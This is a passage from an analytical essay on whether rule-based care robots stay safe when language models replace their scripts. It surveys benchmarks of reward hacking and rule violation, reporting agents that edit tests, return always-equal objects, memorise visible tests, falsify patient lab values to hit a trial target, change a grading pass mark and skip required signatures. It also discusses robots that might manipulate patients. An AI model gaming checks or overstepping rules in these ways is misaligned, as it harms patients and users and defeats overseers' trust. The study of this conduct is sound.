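*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested this on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Some agents trained only to score points. Others also received a penalty whenever the supervisor judged that a move broke the rule. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor blocking its moves.

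| Training | Supervisor blocks moves? | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 851 | 68.5% |
| Points and penalties | No | 142 | 82.0% |
| Points only | Yes | 0 | 46.6% |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 1 | 86.3% |

Penalties alone prevented most violations but far from all. Blocking forbidden moves prevented every violation, but an agent that had trained only for points then lost more than half its games because it had never learned to play well within the rule. Combining the two methods worked best, with only one violation, an accident when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the large pellet.

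Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies break the rule least. If every penalty doubles, every policy's total penalty doubles, so the policies keep the same ranking. This result is useful because the agents treat avoiding violations as a separate objective. But in Arbital's heroin story, the penalty is part of the same total as the happiness score, so a large enough gain could outweigh it.

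*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) used a larger maze with two ghosts and a supervisor written in a different logical language. Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 per 1,000 games under an earlier supervisor. In a still earlier study, agents that gave the rule little weight ate about two ghosts per game.

Hatschka and colleagues identify two ways Pac-Man can still eat a ghost. He and a ghost may reach a large pellet from different directions at the same time, so that he eats the pellet and then immediately eats the ghost. Or two edible ghosts may trap him between them, leaving no move that avoids both. The supervisor fails to anticipate a collision in the first case and has no permitted move in the second. These are much like the ordinary failures of a care robot, and neither is a loophole.

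A "vegetarian" version of the rule protects the blue ghost but allows Pac-Man to eat the orange one. In 1,000 games, he ate about one blue ghost and 788 orange ones, which shows that the ban doesn't remove the agent's incentive to eat ghosts. The researchers left this gap on purpose, but an agent would use an accidental gap in the same way.

The vegan rule leaves almost no room for loopholes, because its wording and purpose are nearly the same. The maze is also simple enough for the researchers to work out every position from which the next move could lead to eating a ghost, and in each one the ghost is at most two steps away. These experiments therefore show that a supervisor can make a learner obey a well-defined prohibition, but they do not test what happens when the wording is imperfect.

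Care duties are often harder to define. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a duty to keep a child dry. Forbidding the agent to make the child wet is not enough, because the agent may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming. Making sure that a patient takes a medicine is a similar duty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses a related risk, which it calls norm avoidance, and tests several ways to limit it in learners with explicit norms.

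### Strong in a small world

Each of these systems was strong relative to its domain, though none was strong in the way Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is, and none could read its rules, as an agent built on a language model can. Eurisko could fight thousands of battles before the tournament, while most human players relied on designs that made sense in real warfare. The merging car could try stopping on the ramp as many times as it needed to discover that doing so increased its reward.

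A narrow domain therefore does not make a system weak, and it can even make a thorough search easier because a small simulator runs quickly. It also helps the people who write the rules, as the Pac-Man researchers found when they worked out the dangerous positions. Whether narrowness favours the rules or the search depends on whether people can describe what matters in terms the system can measure. They can do this for eating a ghost, but it is much harder for a patient's welfare.

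The number of attempts matters too. A robot that learns only from one patient, with four doses a day, gets 1,460 attempts a year, which is few compared with Eurisko's 10,000 battles. Training in a simulated home could provide as many attempts as the engineer wanted, but it would also expose the robot to any flaws in the simulation.

Defenders of the Andersons' robot can reply that, unlike all these systems, it does not maximize a score. It ranks six listed actions by a fixed principle and never tries an action to see how it scores. A faster processor would not help it find a loophole, because its table would still have 1,024 rows.

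The reply is sound, and none of the experiments contradicts it. But it holds because the robot does not search, not because the robot is simple or its task is narrow. Eurisko ran on personal computers from the early 1980s and the insulin controller did only one thing, yet both found loopholes.

The Andersons did use a search while designing their robots, since GenEth looks for bounds that fit the ethicist's examples. But it measures success by agreement with those examples, and people can read the resulting principle before a robot uses it.

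## What changes when the agent understands the rule

Unlike Eurisko or the insulin controller, a language model can read its rules and work out what they are for. This affects loopholes in two opposite ways.

Understanding a rule should prevent some accidents. A model that knew why ALMI had to respect a person's assent would still call for help if that person was unconscious. But the same understanding makes deliberate evasion easier. Before giving its first reminder, a language model in charge of the reminder robot could work out from general knowledge that patients press the button quickly during their favourite programmes, rather than learning this from months of logs.

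Whether it would then time its reminders that way is a separate question. *Ability* here means how likely a model is to find a loophole, and *willingness* means how often it uses a loophole it has found. Willingness in this sense doesn't imply feelings or desires.

Roughly, a model breaks the purpose of a rule at a rate of *a* + *f* × *u*, where *a* is the rate of accidents, *f* is the chance that it finds a loophole and *u* is the chance that it uses one it has found. With some invented numbers, an upgrade can push the total in either direction:

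| | Accidents (*a*) | Finds a loophole (*f*) | Total if it uses half of them | Total if it uses a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Stronger model | 5% | 60% | 35% | 11% |

The upgrade increases violations if both models use half the loopholes they find, but roughly halves violations if both use a tenth. The two effects cancel out when the models use 30% of the loopholes they find.

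Few experiments measure the three quantities separately, which is one reason why their results seem to conflict.

### Ambiguous instructions

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave 14 models a goal and told them to comply with the user's requests. The user then made a request with two readings. The obvious reading was what the user wanted, and the less obvious one suited the model's goal.

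In the simplest test, the model held between 10 and 10,000 objects, such as gold rings, and had to keep as many as possible when a user asked for "some". Giving one ring arguably satisfies the wording, but someone who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen models usually gave more than one, although larger Qwen models gave fewer than smaller ones.

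Llama had understood the request. When Choi and colleagues separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or several, 11 of the 14, including Llama 3.1 70B, answered correctly every time.

The second test used rules that combine "and" with "or". Suppose the tax rate is 30% for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% for everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30% if the rule means "(Texas and married) or donated", but 10% if it means "Texas and (married or donated)". Choi and colleagues also swapped the two rates, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain in one version and lose in the other, while only a model that changed its reading to suit its goal would gain in both.

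A card game used the same kind of rule, with the model trying to score as many points as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the three proprietary models, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and larger Qwen models generally did better than smaller ones. Even Claude was far from getting the better result every time. The card game is better evidence than the tax version, because many models in the tax version thought the government would prefer the lower tax. Some reasoned that high rates can reduce revenue, so they may not have recognized any conflict.

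The third test used 36 stories from earlier research on people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add one sheet. The models that had exploited "some" in the first test also tended to choose the loophole here. How likely people are to use a loophole depends on whether the request comes from a boss or a subordinate, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The price of the objects also made little difference in the first test.

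Overall, stronger models exploited loopholes more. The exceptions were the Qwen models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. These did not exploit the loopholes, although the two largest always identified that the user wanted more than one object. The test cannot show whether they found the other reading and did not use it or never found it, because it checks only whether a model can identify what the user wants.

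The conflict also came from the prompt, which told the models to keep the rings. The experiment shows that a model can exploit an ambiguity when its instructions give it a reason to, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely the model is to do so without one.

### Smaller gaps in stronger models

Coding tasks seem to show the opposite trend. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. The researchers' own versions ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

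The agents could see one set of tests, each of which checked a single feature. The researchers hid a second set that combined the features in ways the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues defined the reward hacking gap as

Δ = *s*visible − *s*held-out

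where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so mainly the hidden tests distinguished strong models from weak ones. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models had one.

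Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in longer programs. The 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. They attribute this to connections between features multiplying much faster than the tests of single features. Still, length is a crude predictor, with an *R*² of 0.21. Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

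More search did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of repeatedly improving a program. The typical gap stayed above zero in all three, and the worst gaps often grew as the search continued. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same run also produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher. The hypothetical reminder planner made the same kind of choice once its list included the television plan.

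### Exploitation or incompetence?

The lookup table is clearly an exploit, but Zhao and colleagues found few like it. Far more often, features that worked separately failed when combined, especially in programs written by weaker models. In one database program, the grouping command could not handle columns from a joined table. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

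Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate, but it is still reward hacking under their definition. By the same standard, a student who does every textbook exercise correctly and then fails the exam has hacked the exercises.

To help separate the possible causes, they added tests of combined features to the visible set in one experiment. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been capable of the work but had lacked the feedback to do it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because combining the features was too difficult. Neither explanation requires the agent to have tried to fool the tests.

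A weak model's gap therefore seems to be mostly accidental. The cause may not matter to the user of a broken database, but it should matter to anyone planning to upgrade the model. A more capable model can make fewer mistakes even if nobody improves the tests, but it may also find exploits more easily.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) largely ruled out incompetence as an explanation by making it impossible to succeed honestly. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require 3 when the correct answer was 2. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

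Here, models that did better on the original problems generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on problems from large software projects, cheated on 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. But the trend did not hold within every model family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and cheated less.

GPT-5 cheated less often on short, self-contained problems with one altered answer (2.9% of the time) than on the large projects. This fits the finding that longer tasks are riskier, although GPT-5 also had more tools to cheat with there.

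Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing but defeated its purpose, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Because the Claude models mostly edited tests, making the files read-only was especially effective against Opus 4.1. It did not stop the other tricks, which GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used more often. Those tricks are examples of what Arbital calls a nearest unblocked strategy.

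Zhong and colleagues also showed that a model's willingness to cheat can change greatly while its ability stays the same. They tried four prompts on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems. o3's cheating rate fell less, from over 85% to 33%. On the large projects, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

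Letting the agents flag a problem for a person and stop also reduced cheating. On the large projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

An agent counts as cheating on this test only if it passes, so a low cheating rate could mean that the agent rarely tried to cheat or that it tried and failed.

### Pressure from a target

Many jobs set targets that nobody can reach honestly, though few include deliberately contradictory tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules, and nearly half of them concern healthcare.

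In one scenario, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The database contains 55 patients, but 25 of them have a lab result just above the limit. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated these results as possible data entry errors, without evidence, and replaced them with lower ones.

Each scenario has two versions. The *mandated* version says that the agent must ensure the result, and the *incentivized* version only states the target and what depends on it. Four language models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, except that no model's score for its own run counted. A median of 3 or more meant an intentional violation. A 2026 revision reports these rates for 12 models:

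| Model | Overall | Incentivized | Mandated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 28.8% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
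| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, which is impressive, but a sample that small means its true failure rate on similar scenarios could be as high as about 9%.

A direct demand did not always make things worse. Of the 80 cases where the two versions led to different results, the model broke the rules only under the mandate in 50 and only under the incentive in 30. Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt demand sometimes triggers a refusal that a softer one does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, refused to inflate bills when told to reach a billing target, but it rewrote the scripts that assigned and checked billing codes when the prompt only described the financial pressure.

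When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models called 247 of the 298 violations unethical. This shows that most of them could apply the relevant standard, but not that they were applying it when they acted. As judges, they had a scoring guide and were looking for misconduct, which they may not have been doing in the middle of a task.

#### Larger models in the same family

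Li and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models from the same families, and the larger model had more violations in one family and fewer in the other. Moving from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b turned ten safe runs into violations and four violations into safe runs. Moving from Qwen3.6-27B to the larger Max Preview turned one safe run into a violation and 13 violations into safe runs.

Two cases show how this happens. In the first, an agent had to grade students under a fixed policy and ensure that at least 85% passed. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script and got a pass rate of 71%. The larger one read the script, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different values until everyone passed.

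In the second, an agent had to choose tests for a patient with fever and severe abdominal pain while keeping the cost low enough for a green rating. The smaller Qwen model ordered only cheap laboratory tests. The larger one recognized that the patient might need urgent surgery, ordered a CT scan and accepted a red rating.

In the first case, extra ability helped the model find a loophole, while in the second it helped the model understand what pursuing the target was putting at risk.

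Newer models were not reliably better either. Violations fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, though only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance variation.

### Rules in the staff handbook

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been trained to be persistent, and they increasingly turned to forbidden methods when they could not solve their tasks. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to test persistence directly.

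Lee and colleagues created 97 scenarios in seven fictional organizations, including a payments company and a regional health system. In each, the agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. The user either states the rule in the request or leaves the agent to find it in an internal document. In the persistence condition, the software tells the agent to finish the task and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. They ran 12 open models and used a program to check whether each agent had changed what the rule protected.

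| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Persistence increased violations, but moving the rule from the request to a document had a much larger effect.

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent used any of the work tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, a language model judged that the agent had written the rule down before acting. In one run, Gemma 4 12B tried to pay a research grant that lacked a signature. It noted that an exceptional payment method was only for payments a bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model refused to pay, even after the software had sent it back to work six times.

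Agents that knew a rule still sometimes broke it by accident. In 37 of the 178 violations in the full judged sample, the agent broke the rule while running a test or by mistake.

With persistence, the violation rate for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Six models were above 70% and the other six were below 15%. Model size explains little of this variation. The rate rose from 72.2% for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 80.9% for the largest, but the lighter GLM 5.3 Flash had a higher rate than GLM 5.3, at 5.2%.

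gpt-oss-20b had a slightly lower rate than gpt-oss-120b, 82.0%, partly because it sometimes did not use the work tools at all. Lee and colleagues detected this by including tasks with no rule, where the same action was permitted. gpt-oss-20b took that action only 63.9% of the time, less than any other model. An agent that fails to do its job can look obedient.

### Current models

Some of the newest models cheat much less on an independent test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space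 in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These models all became available within a fairly short period, so general progress in AI cannot explain the 62-point spread.

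It is too early to conclude that the best models have stopped cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions in hacking exercises after raising concerns about them. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules, but treated some exceptions as acceptable.

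Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

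That increase mixes ability with willingness, because seeing a teammate cheat also teaches an agent how. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and nearly all did when it was labeled "accepted". The method was equally visible in both cases, so the difference reflects willingness.

### Why one capability score is not enough

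The benchmarks disagree about capability partly because they offer agents different choices.

| Test | Can the agent succeed honestly? | What happened as capability rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | It can satisfy the user, but only by giving up some of its own goal | Exploitation generally rose |
| SpecBench | Yes | The gap shrank |
| ImpossibleBench | No | Cheating generally rose, but fell in newer Claude models |
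| Li and colleagues | Often not, because the target is out of honest reach | Violations rose in one family and fell in another |
| Unfinished-Bench | No | No steady trend with size |

In SpecBench, a more capable model can pass the hidden tests by writing a better program, so extra ability reduces the gap even if the model is just as willing to cheat. ImpossibleBench removes that option, so extra ability can only help a model cheat or recognize that it should stop. A care robot could face either situation. A more capable robot might find a kinder way to persuade a patient to take a pill. But if the patient has firmly decided to refuse and the robot still has to log four doses, it is more likely to use its extra ability to get around the rule.

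A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and more places to find a loophole. Pressure, such as a target it cannot reach honestly or an instruction to keep going, gives it a reason to use one. Pressure can also lead the agent to search for longer, so in practice it may increase the agent's ability to find loopholes as well as its willingness to use them.

No single capability score in these studies predicts violations reliably. Higher scores went with smaller gaps in SpecBench and more cheating in ImpossibleBench. Larger models committed more violations in some comparisons and fewer in others. Each benchmark also covers too few models to show whether language models have sudden jumps like the phase transitions Pan and colleagues found.

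Even a direct measure of violations may not carry over to new conditions. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke 15.5% of the rules when users stated them and 89.7% when the same rules appeared in documents. In Li and colleagues' study, models preparing a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, but models doing very similar work for a grant application did so in 4.5%. An engineer who wanted to have a language model manage reminders would have to test it with the robot's own rules, placed where the model would read them, and with the target it would have to meet.

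The engineer would also need to look at how serious the violations were. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they don't cheat more often, because their methods may be harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

A rule-based design is protected in different ways by an agent that cannot find loopholes and by one that can but rarely uses them. The Andersons' 2017 robot cannot look for a loophole under any instructions. GPT-5 could find loopholes under all four prompts in ImpossibleBench, and its rate of using them ranged from 1% to 92% depending on a few sentences in the prompt. Replacing the robot's table with a well-behaved language model might prevent many accidents, but the robot's safety would then depend on the model continuing to behave well when somebody changed the prompt, the target or the place where it found its rules.

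## Whether care robots still fit the assumption

Some engineers have already replaced the care robot's script with a language model, while others still sell scripted machines. A pill dispenser, a talking companion and a mobile home robot, all from 2026, show how well the description of a weak agent still fits care robots.

### A dispenser that films the dose

HiDO Technologies makes the HomeCare System, an automatic pill dispenser for people with dementia. It reads the dose and schedule from a tag in the bottle cap, recognizes the patient's face, releases the pills and films the patient taking them. It also sends reminders to a phone and alerts caregivers.

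Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, tested a prototype with 35 patients and their caregivers. Every pair dispensed at least one dose, and the average usability score was 70.2 out of 100, slightly above the target of 68. But the tests took place in a clinic, with vitamin C tablets that nobody swallowed, so they do not meet the early machine ethicists' assumption that tests resemble deployment. They show that people can work the machine, but not that it makes patients more likely to take their medicines as prescribed.

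Filming the dose closes one loophole that the hypothetical planner exploited, because pressing a button no longer counts as taking a pill. The system's core functions are also mechanical (identifying, dispensing, recording and alerting) and don't include experimenting with ways to persuade a reluctant patient.

Other dispensers have a longer research record. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* covers 25 studies, 11 of them randomized trials. In *Compassion Fatigue, Satisfaction and Automated Medication Dispenser*, Ghanem, Baby and colleagues (2025) followed seven pairs of caregivers and older relatives for three months after they received a dispenser. They found no significant change in how much trouble caregivers had with medicines, but seven pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement.

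### A companion that starts conversations

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how it asks one user every morning how he slept, tells him the weather and sometimes suggests a workout. It can also track medicines, offer to set up a video call and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that Intuition Robotics has moved from pre-programmed conversations to a system that combines several language models.

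Intuition Robotics' code of ethics requires that ElliQ's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" be used for the user's wellbeing. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) analyse this code in *Building a companion*. Two of them work for the company, one as its chief executive. They explain that if a caregiver suggests a goal, the user has to agree before ElliQ promotes it. Health professionals whom the user connects to the robot can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

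Caregivers can use an app to follow how a user engages with ElliQ, but the robot may share data only with the user's explicit permission. A daughter might therefore know that her father talks to the robot every day without knowing what it tells him. The permission rule protects his privacy but makes supervision harder.

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) announces that some people in Washington State on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, can now get the robot. The stated aim is to help them live independently, and the announcement doesn't mention tying payment to results. In an earlier pilot in two counties, 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely, though this figure doesn't measure how much less. The survey covered current participants, which leaves out anyone who had given up on the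 robot, and the company gives no figures for a comparison group.

Independent research has not yet filled this gap. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake et al., 2026) studied whether people in the UK and Japan would accept such a robot, not whether it would make them less lonely. Berlinger and colleagues note that nobody has long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools.

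### A mobile robot with a script

Hello Robot makes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, and sells it for nearly $30,000. It can fetch a water bottle, hold it while someone drinks through a straw, and help read the small print on a prescription. O'Brien (2026) reports in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* on a University of New Hampshire pilot in the home of Brian and Brenda Marquis, who call their robot Robbie. Brian, who has dementia after a brain injury, is 59, younger than most people in elderly care.

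Robbie follows a programmed protocol for exercise, meals, medicines and washing. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no. It prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. In Drescher's terms, Robbie is a situation-action machine with a more capable body than the Andersons' Nao. Brenda says Robbie saves her hours of work a day, but O'Brien reports no measured outcomes.

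| Limit | HomeCare System | ElliQ | Stretch 4 in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Holds | Does not hold for speech | Holds within the protocol |
| Narrow domain | Holds | Mostly gone | Partly holds, across several daily routines |
| Little search | Appears to hold | Weaker, because language models can generate many ways to make a request | Appears to hold |
| No objective to maximize | Appears to hold | Unclear, because it promotes health goals but may not maximize a score | Appears to hold |
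| Human supervision | Video records and alerts | App and alerts, with limits on sharing data | Brenda and the university, though she can now go out |

The limits on Robbie come from its software. According to Robotics 24/7's *Hello Robot unveils Stretch 4 robot that can actively assist people*, Hello Robot expects developers to find new applications for the same machine.

### One action, billions of sentences

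The Andersons' 2017 robot has one action called "remind". For a robot that composes its own sentences, "remind" would include everything it could say to get a patient to take a pill. If a reminder is 20 words long and the language model has only three sensible choices for each word, there are 3²⁰ possible reminders, or about 3.5 billion. An inspector could check the 2017 robot's table in a working day, but checking this list at the same speed would take more than 3,000 years.

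The sentences also differ in important ways. If a patient keeps putting off his heart tablet, the robot could tell him it is due. It could also coax him by mentioning how relieved his daughter would be, flatter him, frighten him with a story about a stroke, or pretend his doctor is about to call and check. A rule that allows six reminders a day permits all of these, and the log would show each as one reminder. The Andersons' duty to respect autonomy would not distinguish them either, because it depends on how often the robot reminds the patient, not on what it says.

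A conversation also lets the robot adjust each sentence to the last reply, and a long one gives it time to try something else if flattery fails. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) draws on eight years of research with voice assistants for older adults. Exchanges with the earlier assistants were typically a single command. In the current study of an assistant built on a language model, some conversations last more than five minutes and go back and forth dozens of times.

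*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that most care robots with language models can converse freely but have little physical autonomy. An engineer who looked only at their motors could therefore miss what they can do through speech. The effect of their words depends on the listener's trust, which can be considerable. *Can AI robots replace family?* describes elderly South Koreans who call their companion robots "human" or "family". ElliQ's code of ethics acknowledges that users often trust and follow its unprompted recommendations.

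Unscripted speech can also prevent some failures of scripted robots. For example, a robot could ask why a patient was refusing a tablet and learn that yesterday's had made him dizzy. In a medication-reminder trial that Zubatiy and colleagues describe, people asked an older-generation assistant questions such as whether it was sure they had not already taken the medicine. The assistant could not explain its reminder or use what they told it.

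### How a target supplies the missing objective

A robot that can choose from a huge number of sentences is much less dangerous if nothing favours the manipulative ones. The Andersons' robots have no score to raise, but a robot given a target for adherence or engagement can have one.

It can enter through the prompt. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) combined the humanoid robot Pepper with the language model GPT-4o to help people with dementia take their medicine. The robot leads the person to the bottle, gives instructions one step at a time and asks for confirmation at the end. The researchers wrote its prompts to handle reluctance and keep people motivated to finish. They also wanted to preserve the person's autonomy, but they measured adherence by task completion, so a patient who refuses for a good reason counts as a failure.

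Twelve healthy adults tested the robot by finding and opening an empty pill bottle. On average, they found the bottle in 29.7 seconds with the robot's guidance and 91.8 seconds when they searched for themselves with optional spoken hints. Everyone did the unguided search first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. There was no pill to refuse, so the study cannot show what the robot would say to someone who did not want one.

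A target can also come from whoever pays for the care. In a trial at the US health insurer Humana, *Incorporating Behavioral Science in Medication Adherence Communication* used prescription claims to measure adherence as the proportion of days for which patients had a supply of their medicine. Medicare uses the same method in its Star Ratings of insurance plans. This proxy is convenient, but a patient can score perfectly by collecting every prescription and taking none of the pills. A robot that maximized this score might therefore arrange refills without getting patients to take their medicine.

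Engagement is a worse proxy, and there is direct evidence of this from care. Zubatiy and colleagues first treated frequent use as a sign of success. But in the medication-reminder trial, which involved seven pairs of patients and caregivers, about 38% of interactions came from breakdowns in conversation, with people repeating or rephrasing what they had said. If an improved version had removed every breakdown and changed nothing else, the number of interactions would have fallen by about 38%, and a team judging by that number would have kept the worse version.

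This kind of selection can exploit a proxy even if the robot does no searching. A company that tries many versions and keeps whichever people use most is searching for whatever raises engagement, including flattery. AINews' *ElliQ expands into proactive care with new AI health agent* reports that ElliQ's average daily interactions rose from 28 to 45 per user as the company added newer models. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Intuition Robotics selects versions this way. Its code of ethics limits how often ElliQ may approach the user each day and requires ElliQ to encourage contact with other people.

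Yet the company also advertises high use as an achievement. Participants in the Washington pilot used ElliQ an average of 60 times a day. They averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, fewer than one a day combined. The other interactions may have been pleasant company, but we can't tell from the count whether they did participants good. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human contact, although it concerns AI companions in general, not care robots.

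None of these care trials compared robots with and without an adherence target. The evidence that targets and prompts affect how often language models break rules comes mainly from simulated office and coding work. The Pepper trial measured workload, speed and usability, and ElliQ users reported how they felt in surveys. A buyer cannot learn from these results how often a care robot would frighten or mislead someone to get them to take a pill.

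### Fixed rules around a language model

Developers often surround the language model with rules that it cannot rewrite. ElliQ, for example, has three layers. The first consists of the safety filters that come with commercial language models. The second is the company's own ethics model, which intercepts medical advice and gives scripted responses on sensitive subjects such as mental health crises. The third is a set of hard-coded rules that keep ElliQ supportive and make clear that it is an AI.

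Qiu and colleagues found that safety measures in this field are generally modest. Some robots can answer only from approved hospital information, and others give a safe stock response when they cannot classify what the user has said. Few studies systematically report how the robots fail or how a caregiver should step in when the system is uncertain.

A filter that checks each reply can catch a recommended dose or a claim to be human. It cannot detect whether the patient swallowed the pill, and it needs information about the patient's daughter to determine whether she is really worried. It would also miss a pattern spread over several weeks, such as raising a health goal whenever the user seems lonely, because each reply could be harmless on its own. A program can enforce a daily limit on approaches by counting them, but the count does not measure how much pressure each one puts on the user.

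Some rules exist only as instructions in the model's prompt. *StretchBot* (2026) includes an example prompt for a robot that coaches people through stretches, and it forbids offering the same help twice unless the user expresses a new need. The model has to judge what counts as the same help or a new need, so the rule relies on the component it is supposed to restrain. To make the robot point at an object, however, the model has to start its reply with a code word for that object. A separate program could reject any code word that was not on an approved list, without relying on the model's judgment.

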